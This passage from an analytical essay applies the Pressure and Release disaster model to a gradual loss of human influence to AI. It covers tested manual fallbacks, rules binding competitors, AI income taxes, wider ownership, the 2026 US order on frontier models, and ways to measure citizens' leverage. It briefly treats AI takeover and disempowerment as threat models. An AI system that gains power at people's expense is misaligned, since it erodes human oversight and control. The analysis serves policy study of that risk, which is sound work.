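They also excluded mass extinctions, which have wiped out up to half of all forms of life, as "beyond the present scale of human systems". They deal only briefly with the worst pandemics, such as the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919, which killed 22 million people in less than two years. In those cases, they write, there was apparently little difference in risk between social groups. A model built to explain unequal harm explains little when the harm is nearly equal, as at Lake Nyos or in a sudden AI takeover.

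A disaster that eventually reaches everyone may still harm some people earlier than others. Malm argues that 6 or 8 degrees of warming would make even the richest people suffer, but that many poor people would have died long before. When the remnants of Hurricane Ida flooded New York in 2021, 11 of the 13 people who died lived in basement apartments. If AI gradually took influence away from people, those with little money or bargaining power would probably lose it first. The model would then be most useful in the early years, while some people had lost more influence than others.

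### A checklist or a causal account

The reviewers who counted citations of *At Risk* present such frameworks only as checklists, not as laws derived from first principles or general results established from many cases. Anderskov thinks the causal account is flawed, but he also calls the model a good "check list" of factors to examine.

The history of the formula fits this modest reading. Anderskov reports that the 1994 edition defined risk as hazard plus vulnerability, while the second edition multiplies the two. Multiplication makes better sense, because addition would give some risk even to a flood on an uninhabited plain. But reasoning alone could justify this change, whereas the same change to a physics formula fitted to measurements would have ruined its predictions.

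If the model is only a checklist, several of the objections matter less. A pilot's checklist doesn't have to explain why planes crash, and it can be the same for every flight. But a checklist can't serve as evidence. Finding "concentrated ownership" on the list gives no reason to believe that it caused a ministry's dependence on AI, which only studies of ministries could show.

A checklist can also fail, and an experiment could test this one fairly cheaply. Forty investigators would receive the documents from an institutional failure whose causes a later inquiry has established, but not the inquiry's report. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get the model. The checklist would have proved useful if the investigators who had it found more of the causes that the inquiry confirmed. It would have done harm if they mainly named more causes that the inquiry had ruled out, which could happen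 because investigators might feel obliged to write something under every heading.

The safer view for AI at present is that the model only sorts causes, since no one has tested its causal chain on AI. The view that it explains disasters is still worth pursuing, because a government that wants to prevent a loss of control needs to know which causes matter.

### Observations that would count against the AI version

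Each link in the chain implies something that researchers could look for. The predictions in this table are inferences from the model.

| Link | Prediction | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| From unsafe conditions to a loss of influence | Citizens lose more influence where offices can't work without AI | They lose just as much where offices have good fallbacks |
| From dynamic pressures to unsafe conditions | Organisations facing strong competition or budget cuts lose their fallbacks sooner | Sheltered organisations lose theirs just as quickly |
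| From root causes to dynamic pressures | If one pressure ends but its root cause remains, another takes its place | No new pressure appears for decades |
| Order of events | Dependence on AI comes before the loss of influence | Officials first stop listening to citizens and then adopt AI |

The first row is the easiest to study, provided that the offices use similar AI systems. Researchers would also have to allow for good management, since a well-run office may both keep its fallback and listen to citizens. An unplanned event could help. If a storm destroyed the paper records that one town used as its fallback but spared those of a similar town, the two would differ for a reason unrelated to management.

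The third row would take the longest, and a defender of the model could always say that the new pressure had not arrived yet, so researchers would have to agree on a deadline in advance. The fourth row matters because if the order were reversed, AI would be a symptom rather than a cause. A government that had already decided to ignore its citizens might buy AI to do so more cheaply, and removing the AI would then restore little of the citizens' influence.

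These tests would show little if researchers chose the causes after seeing the results. They could instead study 20 similar offices now, use the model to name the five most likely to lose the ability to run their services without AI, and publish the list. Five years later, other researchers who had not seen the list would rank all 20 by how much of that ability they had lost. A list chosen at random would contain on average 1.25 of the five worst offices and would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing at least four.

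## Where to intervene, and who decides

A government has to choose what to do before it has strong evidence about which offices lose the ability to work without AI. Gathering that evidence could take five years, and by then some of the losses might be hard to reverse. Measures at different stages of the Pressure and Release model differ in how quickly they could work and who would oppose them. The times and opponents in this table are inferences.

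| Stage | Measure | Time needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conditions | Offices keep a manual fallback and test it | Months | Managers and finance ministries that see spare staff as waste |
| Dynamic pressures | A rule or agreement binds all competitors | Days for an emergency order, years for a law or treaty | Companies, courts and rival governments |
| Root causes | The state taxes AI income, or more people own AI companies | Years for a tax, probably decades for ownership | Large owners, and countries that attract companies with low taxes |

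### Tested manual fallbacks

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process 1,000 claims a day, and 100 of them are urgent because the claimant has no money for food. If one person can process 10 claims a day by hand, 10 people could handle the urgent ones during an outage. If each of them practised one day a month, this would take 120 working days a year in total, or about half of one full-time job.

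Permanently replacing the AI system would take 100 people, but ten trained people could teach the others. If each trained person could train three recruits in three months, the office would have 40 trained people after three months and 160 after six. An office with no trained people left would have to start from nothing. Keeping a small fallback staff could therefore help people reverse a decision to automate, as well as get through an outage.

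To turn practice into a test, someone outside the office should choose the day without warning and publish how many urgent claims the staff completed. A finance ministry might still cut the 10 posts, because it would see the savings immediately but notice the loss only in an emergency.

The evidence from disaster reduction is encouraging but indirect. From 1997 to 2000, a United Nations programme helped residents, officials and scientists in nine cities study the local earthquake risk and write action plans. Wisner and colleagues describe it as a turn towards local participation, but they give no figures on lives saved. They also report the World Bank's finding that preventing disasters costs less than recovering from them. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked without AI, but not whether regular practice would keep a clinic running through an outage.

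### Rules that bind competitors

A company that pays people to check its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a rule requires both to check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such rules, including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets.

They expect these limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. Suppose human checks cost an insurer 0.4 million a year, and the fine for skipping them is 5 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is 0.5 million, so the insurer keeps the checks. If better AI raises that cost to 3 million a few years later, the same fine and the same chance of getting caught would no longer deter the insurer. The regulator would have to catch more than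 60% of offenders or raise the fine.

Countries face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

Governments have restricted technologies before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say the ban curtailed further research, and they cite it as evidence that a technology can be stopped. But few governments relied on changing the weather and no large industry sold it, so giving it up was much easier than giving up AI would be.

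### American rules on the most capable models

The United States government has recently acted much faster than a treaty could. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The announcement led to an executive order in June, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The White House had scrapped an earlier version in May after an internal conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that version as requiring 90 days of testing, though accounts differ on whether the testing would have been mandatory.

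President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need this kind of test.

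Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, which has quite different politics, agrees that the system is voluntary "in name only".

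The public still can't read the White House's AI framework. In August, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test of hacking abilities might help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decisions or how a company can appeal.

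The order deals mainly with a hazard and one unsafe condition, weak computer security. It promises rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This could protect a hospital from hackers while making it more dependent on an AI supplier. The order does not require the hospital to keep a fallback or limit which decisions people may hand over to AI.

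States have gone further in some areas. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, but a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Federal rules made by executive order can also be undone quickly. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

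Wisner and colleagues write that disasters can open a "window of opportunity" for changing policy. An alarming demonstration of hacking seems to have opened one in 2026. A gradual loss of influence might never open one, because it may not look like an emergency at any point.

### New taxes and wider ownership

Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on income from AI. Governments could give some of the money to people who have lost their wages and use the rest to subsidise human work in important fields. For example, a tax on AI companies might pay for hospitals to keep training radiologists.

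Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in redistributing taxes on AI companies to households. Suppose a household earns 100, pays 30 in tax and receives 10 in benefits. If its members lose their jobs to AI, the state might pay it 80 from those taxes. The household would still live fairly well, but the state would have more power over it, because the household would have no taxes to withhold and the state could cut off almost all its income.

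Owning shares might be safer. If the same household received its 80 as dividends, a hostile government would have to seize the shares or tax them away, and courts and other shareholders might resist. This is an inference, and the protection would depend on how well the courts work.

Wider ownership would probably take a long time. Suppose a law made AI companies give a citizens' fund 1% of each company a year by issuing new shares. After 20 years, the original owners would still hold

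0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

and it would take about 69 years for the fund to own half. A faster transfer would face stronger opposition.

Cremer and Kemp cite the historian Walter Scheidel's argument that wealth inequality within countries grows until a pandemic, revolution, state collapse or war of mass mobilisation reduces it. Mass wars may have reduced inequality partly because governments needed so many soldiers and workers. If so, AI could, by replacing them, remove one of the few forces that have spread wealth in the past, though this is an inference.

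Peaceful campaigns have had smaller successes. Wisner and colleagues credit citizens' groups, churches and charities with getting governments to accept the idea of reducing the poorest countries' debts. They hoped that a tax on international financial transfers might also stop seeming utopian, but no such worldwide tax exists. A tax on AI income would face a similar obstacle if companies could move their profits to a country that refused to join.

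### Too radical, too cautious or too demanding

Critics have disagreed about how radical *At Risk* is. In 1996 Keith Smith wrote that work like this could, at worst, "simply call for overall social revolution". In 1998 Middleton and O'Keefe thought the model was circular and the book too timid. They argued that it relied on small improvements and neglected national and international politics so that planners and managers would read it.

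Wisner and colleagues replied mainly to Middleton and O'Keefe. They pointed out that the first edition had covered International Monetary Fund programmes that undermined health in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and aid agencies that promoted a technical fix for floods in Bangladesh. They also said their critics' book "exposes rather than explains". They answered Smith mostly implicitly. Their examples of "radical policies" include land reform, but also clean water and better transport to isolated regions, which many governments have provided without a revolution.

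This reply shows that the book dealt with large causes, but a book can do that and still offer only small remedies. The same criticism would apply to someone who blamed the loss of human control on concentrated capital and then recommended only a monthly practice day.

Haghebaert worried that attention to root causes might distract people from modest state action that saves lives. Wisner and colleagues answered only that they had considered this advice and followed it where they agreed. With AI, fallbacks and work on root causes hardly compete for money, since the benefits office could run its fallback for half a salary. But they may compete for attention, if ministers spend years arguing about who should own AI companies while nobody checks whether the office can work by hand. So it makes sense to start with fallbacks, as long as work on root causes follows.

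A pragmatist critique from 2021 argues that reducing the "underlying causes" of disasters involves so many fields that no practitioner can do it, and that scholars often end up simply blaming governments. It recommends working with local people on whatever matters most to them. In a South African informal settlement, for instance, overgrown shrubs helped fires spread, but clearing them let rainwater run off faster and erode the ground, which a distant expert on fire might have missed.

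Wisner and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their list of intended readers suggests a reply. They wrote for people whose decisions create vulnerability, for officials who try to reduce disasters, and for vulnerable people and those who work with them. Each group can act on a different part of the chain. A hospital manager can test a fallback and tell a minister which budget rule makes the fallback hard to keep, but shouldn't be responsible for changing who owns the world's AI chips.

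### Who names the vulnerable

Experts can also misdescribe the people they are trying to help. Bankoff (2018), in *Remaking the world in our own image*, argues that "vulnerability" belongs to a Western tradition of portraying the rest of the world as poor, diseased and dangerous, and so in need of Western aid and expertise. He links the term to the Cold War, when rich countries sorted others by how "developed" they were. Officials later preferred "resilience". Bankoff thinks this suited governments that wanted to do less, because it made people responsible for their own safety.

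Bankoff places the rise of the term in the 1970s, when he says the Cold War was heating up again under Ronald Reagan, but Reagan didn't become president until 1981. He also accepts that the scholars who promoted the term were criticising Western development policy. And we can't tell from a word's origins whether it describes people correctly.

Wisner and colleagues set aside an earlier version of Bankoff's argument because they consider it accurate but hard to use for preventing disasters. They do so too quickly if the label "vulnerable" affects whose knowledge counts. A researcher in London might call a clinic in Kenya vulnerable because it has no AI, even though its nurses could keep working through an outage that would stop a London hospital. Similarly, a government that told workers to become "resilient" by learning to use AI might be avoiding a decision about what their employers owe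 them.

The people who study global catastrophes are a narrow group. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the field's publications, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. They found no institution in Africa or Asia that focused explicitly on these risks. Their search covered literature in English, so it probably missed some work from elsewhere.

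### When the response does harm

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that a response to a threat will itself do harm. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but people would come to depend on it, and temperatures would rise quickly if a war stopped the spraying for long enough. A hospital that relied on AI to defend itself against AI-assisted hackers could end up in a similar position.

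Cremer and Kemp are especially concerned about an influential approach to existential risk that treats permanent technological stagnation, like human extinction, as a catastrophe. By that definition, a world that permanently gave up advanced AI could count as a disaster even if everyone in it lived well. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They accept that an unusual view may still be correct, but they want researchers to state their moral assumptions and let the public deliberate about them.

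Public deliberation has its own risks, since voters can be wrong and a debate may take longer than an attack. But leaving the decision to experts or security agencies gives them more power, and they may keep it after the emergency. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture. If a state protected people from manipulative AI by deciding what they could read, it would gain power over how they understood the world.

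### Whether citizens still have leverage

All these measures depend on people being able to make governments and companies act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening that ability with faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and rules that keep laws and AI outputs understandable. They doubt direct democracy alone would be enough, because AI could also change what voters want. They admit nobody yet has a compelling picture of how society could use very capable AI while keeping meaningful human influence.

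One sign they propose watching is how well democratic processes still affect outcomes. Opinion polls are a poor guide to this because they measure what people want, not whether they can get it. Even if most people told a pollster that AI was developing too fast, the poll wouldn't show whether they would accept slower progress if it meant more expensive services or worse medicine.

A binding local vote on whether to allow a data centre is better evidence because it can affect whether the centre gets built. Voters have leverage over the company that wants to build, since a data centre needs land, water and electricity in a particular place.

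But people might vote against a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills, without wanting to limit AI itself. Campaigners are also more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so the results can't show how a typical town would vote. And a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another and sell the same AI to both.

If voters rejected a series of data centres, that would be evidence that they still had some influence over AI companies, but not that people could stop a ministry or an employer from relying on AI. Researchers could test this influence more fully by checking, a few years later, whether towns that voted for restrictions got fewer data centres than similar towns that held no vote, and whether total construction had slowed. If companies had built elsewhere instead, voters would have kept control of their own surroundings without changing the pace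 of AI development.
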